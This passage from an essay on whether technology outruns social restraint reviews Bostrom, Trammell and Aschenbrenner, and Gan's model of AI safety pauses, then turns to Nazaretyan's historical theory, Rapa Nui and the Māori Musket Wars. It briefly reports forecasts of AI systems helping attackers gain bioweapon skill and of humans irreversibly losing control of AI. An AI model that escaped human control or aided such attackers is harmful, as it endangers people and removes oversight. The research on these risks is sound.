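Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and he expects little from two of them. Stopping technological development would require people almost everywhere to stop inventing, and he would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone. If 3 million people had the means to cause a catastrophe, a programme that halved the number of would-be attackers would lengthen the average wait for a catastrophe only from about three years to about seven. This is a serious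 problem for the moral enhancement that Savulescu and Persson propose.

The other two are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom argues that a general defence against Type-1 technologies would need real-time surveillance of everyone in the world, in some cases before anyone invents the technology. It would also need governance that reaches every country, since one unpoliced territory could be enough to make the defence fail. If von Neumann was right that people would accept a worldwide authority only after a disaster, this defence will usually come too late.

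Surveillance on this scale is itself dangerous. Toby Ord has called the worst outcome a "world in chains", which the newsletter essay *AI acceleration* describes as a global totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. The risk of tyranny should be counted alongside the risk of attack. A world surveillance system with a 0.3% chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny would create as large a hazard as the 30,000 capable people in the first example.

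Rare attackers are also hard to find. If 3 million people had the means to attack, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about one attack every three years. If the authorities wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, they would flag 3,000 people a year, or roughly 10,000 for every real attacker. They would have to either ignore most alarms or punish innocent people.

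Bostrom says his argument does not settle whether stronger surveillance or global governance would be desirable overall. He also suggests narrower measures, such as governments leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes DNA. Monitoring a few suppliers intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring the whole population, and a false alarm delays an order instead of putting someone in prison. This approach works only while the dangerous step requires something that only a few suppliers can provide.

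### People who could have, but didn't want to

The formula treats *q* as the same for everyone. Amodei argues, in discussing AI and terrorism, that it has varied between people and that this has protected the world. The same person has rarely had both the ability and the motive to kill on a large scale. People able to create a plague have usually spent years in training and have a career to lose, while those disturbed enough to want to kill strangers at random usually lack the necessary skill and patience.

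AI could give the skill to people who already have the motive. In passages that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reprints from his essay, Amodei says that most individual attackers are disturbed people whose behaviour is unpredictable, and that the unskilled ones might have gained the most from AI. He worries about the risk added up over millions of people and several years, which is the same reasoning as exp(−*qNT*), though he "would bet against" an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible.

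If he is right, the growth in the number of capable people understates the growth in risk. Suppose that 30,000 specialists each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that AI then gives the same ability to 3 million other people, each ten times as likely to use it. The number of capable people grows about a hundredfold, but the expected number of catastrophes grows about a thousandfold, from 0.003 a year to about 3, or one every four months on average.

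New technology may also change people's willingness to use a weapon. Amodei points out that advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of particular ancestries. Some people who would never release a weapon that could kill their relatives might release one they believed would spare their families.

The separation of ability from motive never gave complete protection. Bostrom notes that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Organisations can recruit the expertise their leaders lack, so the separation protects better against lone attackers than against groups. There is also no good estimate of *q* for ordinary people. Most people who say they want to kill on a vast scale never try, and an AI that gave them the knowledge would not necessarily make them persist.

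### How long before small groups catch up

States usually acquire a destructive tool before small groups do, because they can spend more and hire more specialists. This gives societies a warning period when they can see what the tool does while only a few governments have it. The period is shorter when the tool gets cheaper quickly.

Imagine a weapon that costs a state $1 billion to develop. An organisation with $1 million can afford it once the cost has halved ten times, and a person with $1,000 can afford it after ten more halvings. If the cost halves every three years, the organisation can afford the weapon thirty years after the state develops it, and the individual after sixty. If the cost halves every year, those times fall to ten and twenty years. A society that took fifty years to respond, as Ogburn thought America had over workers' compensation, would be ready about ten years before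 individuals could afford the weapon in the slower case, but about thirty years too late in the faster one.

Price is only part of the barrier. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, draws on a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of laboratory work. For nuclear terrorism, a main obstacle was getting the materials. A stock of uranium can stay under guard indefinitely, whereas skill can spread, and a capable AI tutor might speed this up. How far such a tutor could help is uncertain, because laboratory workers learn many techniques by practice and never write them down.

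Clancy borrows Sagan's phrase "time of perils" for a period that begins when scientific progress lets a wider range of states and other groups design new viruses, causing a sudden jump in the yearly risk. Faster science would start this period sooner. It might also bring forward the vaccines and detection systems that end the danger, so its effect on the total risk is not obvious.

### Why going faster might be safer

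The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make the most developed argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They study the risk of an existential catastrophe, which they, like Ord, define as extinction or a permanent loss on that scale.

A more general model lets the hazard rate change over time. Adding up the rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the chance of surviving is exp(−*X*). The formula exp(−*qNT*) is the special case in which the hazard rate stays at *qN* for *T* years. If the hazard rate never falls, *X* grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, even if the rate is very low. Civilisation can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls quickly enough for *X* to stay finite.

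Next they assume that the hazard rate depends on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology then adds to *X* its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends at that level. If technology advances twice as fast throughout, the world spends half as long at each level, and *X* halves.

The invented numbers below show the effect, with perfect safety after the last stage.

| Stage of technology | Hazard rate per year | Time at normal speed | Time at double speed |
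|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 50 years | 25 years |
| Most dangerous | 0.5% | 40 years | 20 years |
| Late | 0.1% | 50 years | 25 years |
| **Cumulative risk** | | **0.30** | **0.15** |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | | **26%** | **14%** |

People living through the faster path would probably think it a mistake, because they would face a 12% risk in the first fifty years, compared with 5% at normal speed. The early risk is higher because they would reach the dangerous stage sooner. The benefit comes later, because the faster path has fewer dangerous years in total.

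Stopping looks worse still over a long enough period. If a world halted for good in the most dangerous stage, its total risk would reach 26% after fifty years and keep climbing. A world that halted in the early stage would take 300 years to reach the same figure. Stopping early could therefore be reasonable for somebody who cared mainly about the next two centuries, but not for somebody who cared about the whole future. If no safe stage lies ahead, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration could then bring it sooner.

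Nothing so far explains why a safe stage should exist. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, suggested that wealth would create one. According to a *Summary* of his paper, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the draft treated consumption as the source of the danger, when technology was more plausible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model ties the danger directly to technology, and they believe this answers his objection.

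In that model, a single planner decides how much consumption society should give up for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to *A*^α *x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. More technology raises the hazard and more sacrifice lowers it. The model requires β to exceed α, so a society could become safer by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further gains on protection.

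As people grow richer, another car or holiday matters less to them, and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. Survival is possible in the model only if this effect is strong enough that doubling consumption cuts the value of a little extra consumption by more than half. The hazard rate then rises while society is poor and falls as it grows rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have found similar ones in models of pollution.

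Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall around the middle of the century. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65%. Even on these assumptions, which favour speed, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

### The assumptions behind the result

The result holds for a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on their own timetable, in proportion to the square of elapsed time. If the danger grows with the square root of time, *X* is finite and civilisation can survive. If the dangerous technology accelerates so that it grows with time to the power 1.5, *X* becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

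This counterexample is almost exactly the theory that technology outruns restraint, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's asymmetric acceleration is unbalanced in the same way. Anyone who accepts that theory cannot use the balanced result to argue for speed, though someone who thinks wealth and technology will make restraint grow with them can.

The planner, who weighs everyone's safety against everyone's consumption, is an equally large assumption. No such person exists, and companies in a race do not act like one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though each should expect to end up worse off. In this setting, more wealth can make the prize more tempting.

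There is some evidence for the effect of wealth. Clancy reports that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But much of this spending protects the people who pay for it. Protection against a global catastrophe also benefits those who pay nothing, so free riding could keep spending on it low even in a rich world. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives this as one reason why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on such risks. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI, and conclude that actual spending is far lower. If so, current policy is well below the standard that the argument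 for speed assumes.

Some danger also comes from the act of inventing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, as opposed to the state risk of living with what already exists. Doing experiments sooner doesn't change the total transition risk if each experiment carries a fixed risk, but it raises the total if experiments become more dangerous when people rush them or run many at once.

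Faster progress lowers state risk but can raise transition risk. Suppose that at today's pace, a stretch of progress carries a state risk of 0.2 and a transition risk of 0.1. Speeding up by some factor divides the state risk by that factor and, if haste makes every step proportionally more dangerous, multiplies the transition risk by the same factor. The total is 0.30 at today's pace, falls to 0.28 at 1.4 times that pace, and returns to 0.30 at double the pace. With the two starting figures swapped, the safest pace is about 0.7 times today's. Nobody has measured either risk for the real world, so we cannot tell from this model whether to speed up or slow down.

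In a later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner address this trade-off and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business blog 2PM, stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks". The blog then tells executives that "risk is not eliminated by waiting" and that they should outrun it. That advice is much stronger than the economics supports, because a positive safest rate could still be lower than today's, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their work is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies. In the 2024 model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

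### Pausing in order to learn

A pause during which people learn how to make a technology safe is very different from permanent stagnation. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its systems more capable, and making them safer. In the model, part of the hazard comes from operating the current system and part from each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both, for current and later systems.

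Whether a short pause reduces the total risk comes down to one comparison. The benefit of a month is the share of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, multiplied by the cumulative hazard still ahead. The cost is the hazard of running the current system for that month. If nobody learns anything, the benefit is zero and the pause only adds exposure, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case against stagnation. (Gan finds an exception in which computing power keeps growing during an early pause, so that the company later passes through the dangerous levels faster.)

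Gan takes the numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI advances from automating all software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually every mental task in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. At the start, the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.39. Pausing for a month of safety research removes about 8% of that, or about 0.12, and adds only about 0.002. By month 16, the system is so dangerous to operate, and so little development remains, that pausing to do safety research at the usual rate would increase the risk.

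The safest plan Gan describes devotes a full year to safety research and then follows the original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can repeat its earlier progress with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers receive nothing for two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the service.

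This works only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows whether it is. The 8% figure holds only if productivity is at least 69% of the level Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Below 57%, no plan can keep the monthly hazard under the scenario's limit without falling more than a year behind, about the time a rival would need to catch up. The 75% is also a judgement, and it is high compared with the 5% to 10% that the median AI researcher gave in surveys Gan cites. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rules and that inspectors can tell safety research from other research, which may be difficult.

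Gan and the economists who favour growth reach different conclusions, but in both models, time spent near a dangerous technology adds risk unless it produces protection. They disagree about whether protection comes mainly from general progress and wealth or from work that people have to choose to do.

### Protection first

If protection matters more than overall speed, the order of inventions matters too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Some writers call this approach differential technological development.

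Getting the order right can be very valuable. In the earlier example, 3 million people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a defence will eventually stop 99% of attempts.

| When the defence arrives | Risk over the first 20 years of access |
|---|---|
| Before wide access | 6% |
| 2 years after | 48% |
| 5 years after | 79% |
| 10 years after | 95% |

The weapon, the defence and the attackers are the same in every row. If a society prepared the defence in advance, it could let access spread and face a moderate risk. If it started only after a first serious harm, it would probably suffer the catastrophe before the defence was ready.

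Von Neumann's doubts about separating useful from harmful techniques also apply here. He observed that attempts to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years, but Clancy replies that a few years may now be enough. If advanced AI could soon produce strong defences against engineered viruses, delaying the viruses by five years might prevent the attacks altogether. That reply depends on AI helping defenders more than attackers during those years, which is uncertain. A defence also reduces risk only once people use it, so a vaccine design would not help if no factory could produce it in quantity.

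Slowing all of science until the defences are ready would forgo large benefits. Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Assuming new biological dangers could never end civilisation, they would have to raise the world's annual death rate by about 0.15 percentage points to outweigh the benefits of faster science, and the forecasts he uses are well below that.

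The possibility of extinction can change whether faster science does more good than harm. Clancy calculated the yearly risk implied by two groups of forecasters, and the specialists' figure was 140 times that of generalists with good forecasting records. On the specialists' figure, in one version of his model, faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values humanity's long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. On the generalists' figure, which Clancy leans towards, only someone who valued the future enormously more would reach that conclusion.

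## Societies before industry: did tools destroy those who made them?

Pre-industrial history provides evidence about weapons that people used, whereas Clancy's forecasts concern weapons that nobody has built yet. Nazaretyan thought this history showed that many societies had destroyed themselves through their own power. His version of the theory is the most ambitious, because he proposed a general law and tried to test it with numbers.

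### Techno-humanitarian balance

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz observed that animals with dangerous teeth or claws tend to have strong inhibitions against killing their own kind. Human ancestors were fairly harmless and had weaker inhibitions, but then they learned to make stone weapons. In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, Nazaretyan (2009) argued that culture had to supply the restraint that instinct did not. He thought this restraint first took the form of a fear that the dead would return for revenge.

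From this he derived a law of "techno-humanitarian balance", which holds that the more powerful a society's weapons and means of production are, the better it must regulate its members' behaviour to survive. Nazaretyan wrote the relation as *S* = *f*₁(*R*) / *f*₂(*T*), where *S* is the society's ability to avoid disasters of its own making, *R* is the quality of its cultural regulation and *T* is its technological potential. A higher *T* helps a society survive outside shocks, such as droughts and invasions, but exposes it more to the mistakes of its own leaders and crowds.

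On this account, societies that could not adapt to the power of their tools died out, and the better regulated ones survived. A new tool brings rapid growth, and success makes people feel that resources are endless and that the next war will be small and victorious. Eventually growth reaches a limit. Most societies then collapse, and invaders or epidemics only complete the process. In a few large, culturally diverse regions, people instead found new values and a new way of living. Nazaretyan counted seven such turning points, from the first stone tools to the present.

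Nazaretyan wrote in *On the Mechanisms of Moral Development in Evolutionary Historical Psychology* that crowding had, if anything, increased aggressive impulses, so better restraint must explain any fall in killing.

### Checking his examples

Nazaretyan's quickest example is a Khmer hill tribe that acquired American carbines during the Vietnam War. He says the hunters wiped out the local game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. He took the story from a 1994 Russian article and does not name the tribe, date the events or say how many people died. The region was also a war zone, which gave people other reasons to leave. He concedes that such cases look artificial because the weapons came from outside.

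The largest example is from the end of the Ice Age. Hunters with bows, spear-throwers and traps killed far more than they could eat, up to 90% of large animal species disappeared, and human numbers fell until some groups took up farming. Hunting probably contributed to the extinctions, but researchers still disagree about how much of the loss was due to climate. The oldest known human camp on Wrangel Island in the Arctic is a few centuries younger than the last known mammoth there, which weakens Nazaretyan's best evidence, that mammoths survived on the island until people arrived.

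He also relied on a 2001 genetic study to argue that Europe's hunters had become farmers by changing their minds. He considered this the first time a new idea had prevailed without the removal of the people who held the old one. Ancient DNA has since contradicted this by showing that Europe's first farmers descended mainly from migrants from Anatolia, who largely replaced the hunters while mixing with some of them.

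Iron is Nazaretyan's best case. Bronze weapons were expensive, so small professional armies did the fighting. Iron was cheap enough to arm most men, and from about the twelfth century BC wars became bloodier, while kings boasted in carved inscriptions of how many people they had killed. Nazaretyan believed that the prophets and philosophers of the middle of the first millennium BC, among them the Buddha, Confucius and Socrates, were responding to this danger. He cites Cyrus of Persia, who took Babylon in 539 BC and announced that he had come to protect its people and gods from their own king.

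If these dates are right, restraint took five or six centuries to develop, and iron did not destroy civilisation in the meantime. The evidence for the change is also thin. Kings' boasts are unreliable evidence of how many people they killed, and Nazaretyan himself calls Cyrus's proclamation a trick. Massacres also continued after the philosophers' time. The Chinese historian Sima Qian reports that the state of Qin killed 400,000 prisoners in 260 BC, two centuries after Confucius. The number is probably exaggerated. Qin went on to conquer all its rivals, but its dynasty fell within fifteen years of doing so.

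Nazaretyan states that the Thirty Years' War killed 80–90% of the adult men in Central Europe. Modern historians usually estimate that the German lands lost between 15% and 35% of their total population, mostly to disease and hunger. Nazaretyan also credits the peace of 1648 with sparing Europe the worst religious wars for 250 years. That description leaves out the Napoleonic Wars, in which millions died.

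The main weakness, which better examples would not remove, is that Nazaretyan never measured restraint, *R*. He wrote that the methods for estimating it, and the functions *f*₁ and *f*₂, were still under consideration. Without a separate measure, anyone applying the law has to infer a society's restraint from whether it survived, and no history could contradict a law used this way. Nazaretyan calls Confucian China a textbook case of restraint far exceeding technology, yet the Taiping civil war killed some 20 million people there in the 1850s and 1860s.

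### The bloodshed ratio

Nazaretyan proposed one numerical check. If weapons became deadlier and people lived closer together, but the share of people killed did not rise, something must have restrained them. His bloodshed ratio for a century is the number of deliberate killings, in war, political repression and everyday violence, divided by the sum of the world's population at the beginning, middle and end of the century.

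He counted 100 to 120 million war deaths in the twentieth century, about 1% of a population sum of 10.1 billion, and 35 million in the nineteenth, also about 1% of a sum of 3 billion. Adding repression and everyday violence raised the twentieth-century share to 4–5%.

Small changes in the inputs alter the trend. Common estimates of world population for 1800, 1850 and 1900 add up to nearly 4 billion, not 3 billion. With that correction, the nineteenth-century ratio for war falls to about 0.9%, and the twentieth century becomes the more violent of the two. The twentieth-century total is also uncertain. Nazaretyan says that war, repression and everyday violence killed roughly equal numbers of people, but three shares of about 1% make 3%, not 4% or 5%. He had no counts for the distant past and used indirect evidence, such as a remark by the biologist and geographer Jared Diamond that murder is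 a leading cause of death in bands and tribes.

Skeletons now provide a better comparison. Halstead and Thomson (2022) compared nearly 13,000 skeletons of hunter-gatherers with nearly 12,000 of early farmers, all from the first millennia after the Ice Age. They found signs of violent death on 1.7% of the hunter-gatherers and 5.2% of the farmers. After correcting for wounds that leave no mark on bone, they estimated that 3.4% and 9.2% had died violently. They also converted these shares into yearly rates. Nazaretyan's ratio can be converted in the same way. It divides the deaths over a hundred years by three times the average population, so a ratio of 1% equals 30 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

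| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers (Halstead and Thomson) | 103 |
| Early farmers (Halstead and Thomson) | 277 |
| Twentieth century, war only (Nazaretyan) | 30–36 |
| Twentieth century, all violence (Nazaretyan) | 120–150 |

The methods differ, and Nazaretyan includes indirect war deaths that would leave no trace on a skeleton. Even so, his total for the twentieth century is no lower than the estimate for hunter-gatherers. If these figures are roughly right, violence rose when people settled to farm and fell later, rather than declining steadily throughout history. Early farming populations also grew despite the killing, so even a very violent society can be far from collapse.

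### Has violence declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence has declined. He estimated that war caused an average of about 15% of deaths at a set of prehistoric sites, compared with about 3% in the twentieth century, even counting genocides and man-made famines. He attributed the decline to states, trade, and the spread of reason and empathy. His firmest evidence is the homicide rate in western Europe, which fell from tens of killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century.

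Anthropologists have criticised the prehistoric half of the comparison. Brian Ferguson argued that Pinker's list favours unusually violent sites. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found in 2017 that war kills a smaller share of people in larger populations, whatever their form of society. Five deaths in a raid on a village of 100 are 5% of its population, which in a country of 50 million would be 2.5 million deaths. A lower percentage in a large state may therefore be weak evidence of its people's self-control. The same problem affects Nazaretyan's comparison of Aboriginal Australian wars with the Second World War.

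The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb questioned the modern half. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016) covers wars of the past 2,000 years, and a few enormous ones dominate the total. In such data the average of past wars understates the true average, because the largest possible war has probably not happened yet. Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the time between very large wars. If wars on the scale of the Second World War came at random once a century on average, the chance of going 81 years without one would still be about 44%, so the peace between great powers since 1945 is weak evidence of a lasting change.

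Pinker had acknowledged in his book that another great war was possible. Some later work supports his claim that violence has declined. In 2020 Céline Cunen and colleagues found signs that wars between states had become less deadly, most likely from around 1950. Cirillo and Taleb's objection applies much less to the decline in homicide, since no single murder can dominate the total.

The average rate of violence is also the wrong measure for testing the theory that technology outruns restraint. A world with fewer murders and wars could still be in greater danger of collapse if its largest possible war had become much worse.

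### Restraint measured without survival

Researchers can avoid Nazaretyan's circular reasoning by recording how societies treated their enemies, whatever happened to those societies later. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, did this for 73 societies. The paper divided enemies into eight groups, four age groups for each sex, and gave a society one point for each group its fighters tended to kill. A score of 1 usually meant they killed only young men, and 8 meant they killed everyone. Thirty-three of the societies scored 8 at least some of the time.

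The scores had no clear relationship with population, levels of government or centralisation. Greater complexity changed the score by an estimated −0.13 points (95% interval −0.83 to 0.58). Societies that expanded by conquest may have killed more widely, but that result was compatible with no effect. Some small societies had firm rules, such as the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea, who gave immunity to women, children, refugees and the wounded.

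If powerful societies that lacked restraint had died out, we might expect the large survivors to spare more of their enemies, but Basava found no sign of this. The test is indirect, because it measures complexity instead of weapons and leaves out wars between nation states from 1914 onwards. A society might also need restraint among its own members more than mercy towards outsiders. Nineteenth-century European states, for example, were fairly peaceful at home while their colonial wars killed millions.

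### Weapons first, institutions later

The Seshat databank, in which researchers record what is known about past societies century by century, makes it possible to ask which came first. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) noted which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had. The societies came from 35 regions and covered almost 10,000 years up to the Industrial Revolution.

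Well-armed societies were usually also large, with developed government, writing and money. But when Turchin and colleagues used conditions in one century to predict weapons in the next, a society's size and institutions made no detectable difference. The main predictors were the weapons a society already had, world population, closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and the spread of iron and cavalry. Societies seem to have acquired weapons largely because the world had more inventors and they had more neighbours to copy or fear. This supports the premise that technology can advance whether or not institutions develop with it.

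*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022) tested 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined farm productivity with military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. States tended to grow larger and better organised after the new weapons spread, which is nearly the opposite of Nazaretyan's claim that iron almost destroyed the societies that used it. A likely reason is competition, since a society facing mounted archers had to organise or submit.

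Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, studied the order in which size and administration developed, using 414 data points from 285 societies in 30 regions. On average, societies first grew in population and territory. Growth in size then slowed relative to improvements in writing, record-keeping and money, and once these had developed, growth in size again outpaced them. Upper Egypt reached the first of these turning points around 3600 BC. Cahokia, a large Native American settlement near modern St Louis, came close around AD 1200 but never reached it.

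Shin and colleagues suggest that some unexplained collapses may have happened because societies outgrew their ability to handle information, but they say the Seshat database is too small to test this. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* points to many societies that shrank because they failed to develop institutions for controlling larger areas, although increases in complexity were more common than decreases. Both findings fit a pattern in which institutions lag behind a society's growth and the society usually then adjusts or retreats.

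The studies are not independent. Six of the eight quantitative works on social complexity listed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* draw on the Seshat databank, so an error in it could affect all six. Seshat also records how capable institutions were, which is different from how much they restrained anyone. For example, a state with good records can feed its people in a famine or draft them for a war of conquest.

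### Other explanations of collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered a different explanation in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, rules and public works, all of which take resources. They start with the solutions that take the fewest, so each further addition takes more and achieves less. Eventually a society uses nearly all its resources to maintain itself and has no reserve for the next shock.

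Rome is his main example. Conquest at first paid for itself, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC the Romans stopped taxing themselves. Later they ran out of rich neighbours to plunder but still needed soldiers to guard their long frontiers. Emperors kept reducing the silver in the coinage, and by about AD 270 the main "silver" coin was almost entirely base metal. Heavier taxes then drove some farmers off their land. Many of the western empire's subjects may have been better off after it broke up.

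Tainter's theory implies that too much administration can be as dangerous as too little, because restraint takes resources to maintain. A society that created a new inspectorate for every new technology could weaken itself. The theory is hard to test, since nobody can measure how much a whole society gained from its last increase in complexity. Societies can also choose to simplify. Tainter later pointed to the Byzantine Empire, which lost much of its territory in the seventh century and survived by adopting a cheaper army and a simpler administration.

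Luke Kemp, a researcher at CSER, puts more weight on inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), which covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years, he describes most large states as systems in which a few people dominated the rest. Such states arose where rulers could seize stored grain, control the best weapons and stop people from leaving. As elites took more, they fought one another for position and left the population poorer and less willing to defend the state. Eventually a drought, an epidemic or an invasion brought the state down. Ordinary people often did well afterwards. In parts of Europe, for example, skeletons show that people grew taller after Rome fell.

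Weapons matter in Kemp's account mainly because a few people could monopolise them, whereas the modern fear is that too many people will have them. The failure he describes also involves a conflict of interest, since rulers gained from the arrangement that ruined the state. Almost every large pre-industrial state was very unequal, so his evidence includes few equal ones for comparison. Marten Scheffer, Kemp and others found in 2023 that a pre-modern state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Growing inequality could explain this, but so could Tainter's rising costs or damage to the land.

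### Bostrom's exceptions and Rapa Nui

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom remarks that no human civilisation appears to have been destroyed by its own inventions, although some were destroyed by inventions made elsewhere. European ships and weapons, for example, were catastrophic for the peoples of the Americas and Australia. He attributes the lack of self-destruction to luck rather than careful policy. It offers only limited comfort about the future, because no pre-industrial society had a tool with which a few people could kill everybody.

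In a note, Bostrom allows two possible exceptions on a smaller scale, both from Diamond's *Collapse* (2005). One is the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, in what is now Colorado, who according to Diamond cut down their forests and suffered as a result. They left the area in the late thirteenth century amid drought and violence, and many moved south, where their descendants still live. The other is Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, which Diamond considered the clearest case of a society destroying itself by overusing its resources.

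In Diamond's account, Polynesian settlers found Easter Island covered in palms. They cleared the trees for farmland, fuel and canoes, and to move the giant statues that rival chiefs put up. By the seventeenth century the forest was gone. Without large trees the islanders could not build seagoing canoes, and the exposed soil eroded. Diamond thought a population of perhaps 15,000 or more then fell by about 70%, amid war and cannibalism, before the Dutch arrived in 1722 and found a few thousand people.

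Researchers agree that Easter Island lost its forest, but they partly disagree about the cause. The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo argue that rats brought by the settlers ate the palm nuts and stopped the forest from growing back. They also dispute the evidence for war. Lipo and colleagues measured more than 400 of the obsidian blades that earlier writers had taken for spearheads, and found that the shapes varied too much for specialised weapons and suited everyday cutting. Radiocarbon dates suggest that islanders were still building statue platforms after the Dutch visit.

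The size of the supposed fall depends on how many people lived there at the peak. In 2017 Cedric Puleston and colleagues calculated that the island could have fed more than 17,000 people. In 2024 Dylan Davis and colleagues used satellite images to map the islanders' rock gardens, where stones protected the soil and kept it moist. The gardens covered only 0.76 square kilometres, far less than earlier estimates, and together with fishing and other crops could have supported about 3,000 people. If that is right, the population was never as high as 15,000.

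Genetic evidence can test for a collapse without relying on estimates of farmland. When a population crashes, the survivors' descendants share more of their recent ancestors, so their DNA is more alike. J. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains date from between 1670 and 1950. They compared the results with simulated population histories and ruled out a severe crash in the seventeenth century. The population had instead grown slowly from its small founding group until the 1860s. A sample of 15 genomes might not reveal a decline milder or briefer than the collapse Diamond described.

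The Easter Islanders lost their forest and adapted by gardening among stones. The collapse that records confirm came later and had outside causes. In 1862 and 1863, slave raiders from Peru carried off about 1,500 people, and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 only about 110 islanders were left.

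## Muskets in New Zealand, 1807 to the 1840s

Slave raiders from overseas did more damage to Rapa Nui than the islanders' own tools did. In Polynesian New Zealand, outsiders supplied muskets, which Māori used against one another. Perhaps 100,000 Māori lived there in the early nineteenth century, in rival iwi (tribes) and smaller kin groups called hapū, with no king or court above them. Historians usually call the conflicts they fought between 1807 and 1845 the Musket Wars.

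War was already part of Māori politics and followed rules. Under the principle of utu, or reciprocity, a group that suffered an insult or a killing had to restore the balance, though not always by force. NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website, lists diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and the seizure of property among the alternatives. Māori fought with clubs and other hand weapons, usually in autumn, after storing food for the winter. Many fights killed few people, although thousands may have died in the battle of Hingakākā around 1790.

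### From Moremonui to Mātakitaki

The side with muskets lost the first battle in which they were used. In 1807 about 500 warriors of Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, marched against Ngāti Whātua and Te Roroa with a few muskets. According to *The Musket Wars*, a history programme from the public broadcaster RNZ, the defenders attacked first at Moremonui. Their leader, Murupaenga, told his men to drop flat when the muskets fired, and they reached Ngāpuhi before anyone could reload. Tāoho, a Te Roroa chief related to Ngāpuhi by marriage, called a halt to the killing.

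Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers died. He concluded that Ngāpuhi needed far more muskets. During the 1810s he encouraged missionaries to settle in the Bay of Islands, because a mission would attract trade. From 1818 Ngāpuhi war parties raided widely with guns. In 1820 he sailed to England, where he worked with Cambridge scholars on a Māori dictionary and met George IV, who gave him a suit of chainmail. On the way home in 1821 he stopped in Sydney and acquired at least 300 muskets.

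The following year about 3,000 Ngāpuhi attacked Mātakitaki, a group of fortified villages (pā) sheltering about 5,000 people of the Waikato tribes. Most of them were unfamiliar with gunfire, and they ran. A bridge over a deep ditch collapsed, and the crowd trampled or smothered many of those who fell. Up to 1,500 people died that day, many because of the panic rather than gunfire.

### Paying for guns

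Around 1820 a tribe could trade 200 baskets of potatoes for a single musket, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, so tribes had to produce far more than they ate. The artist Augustus Earle, quoted in Scoop's *Sale of muskets a hit at Kerikeri Mission*, saw Ngāpuhi in 1827 raising potatoes, pigs and flax to exchange for firearms. Captives did much of the work, so a victory gave a tribe more labour to produce food, which it traded for guns for the next raid.

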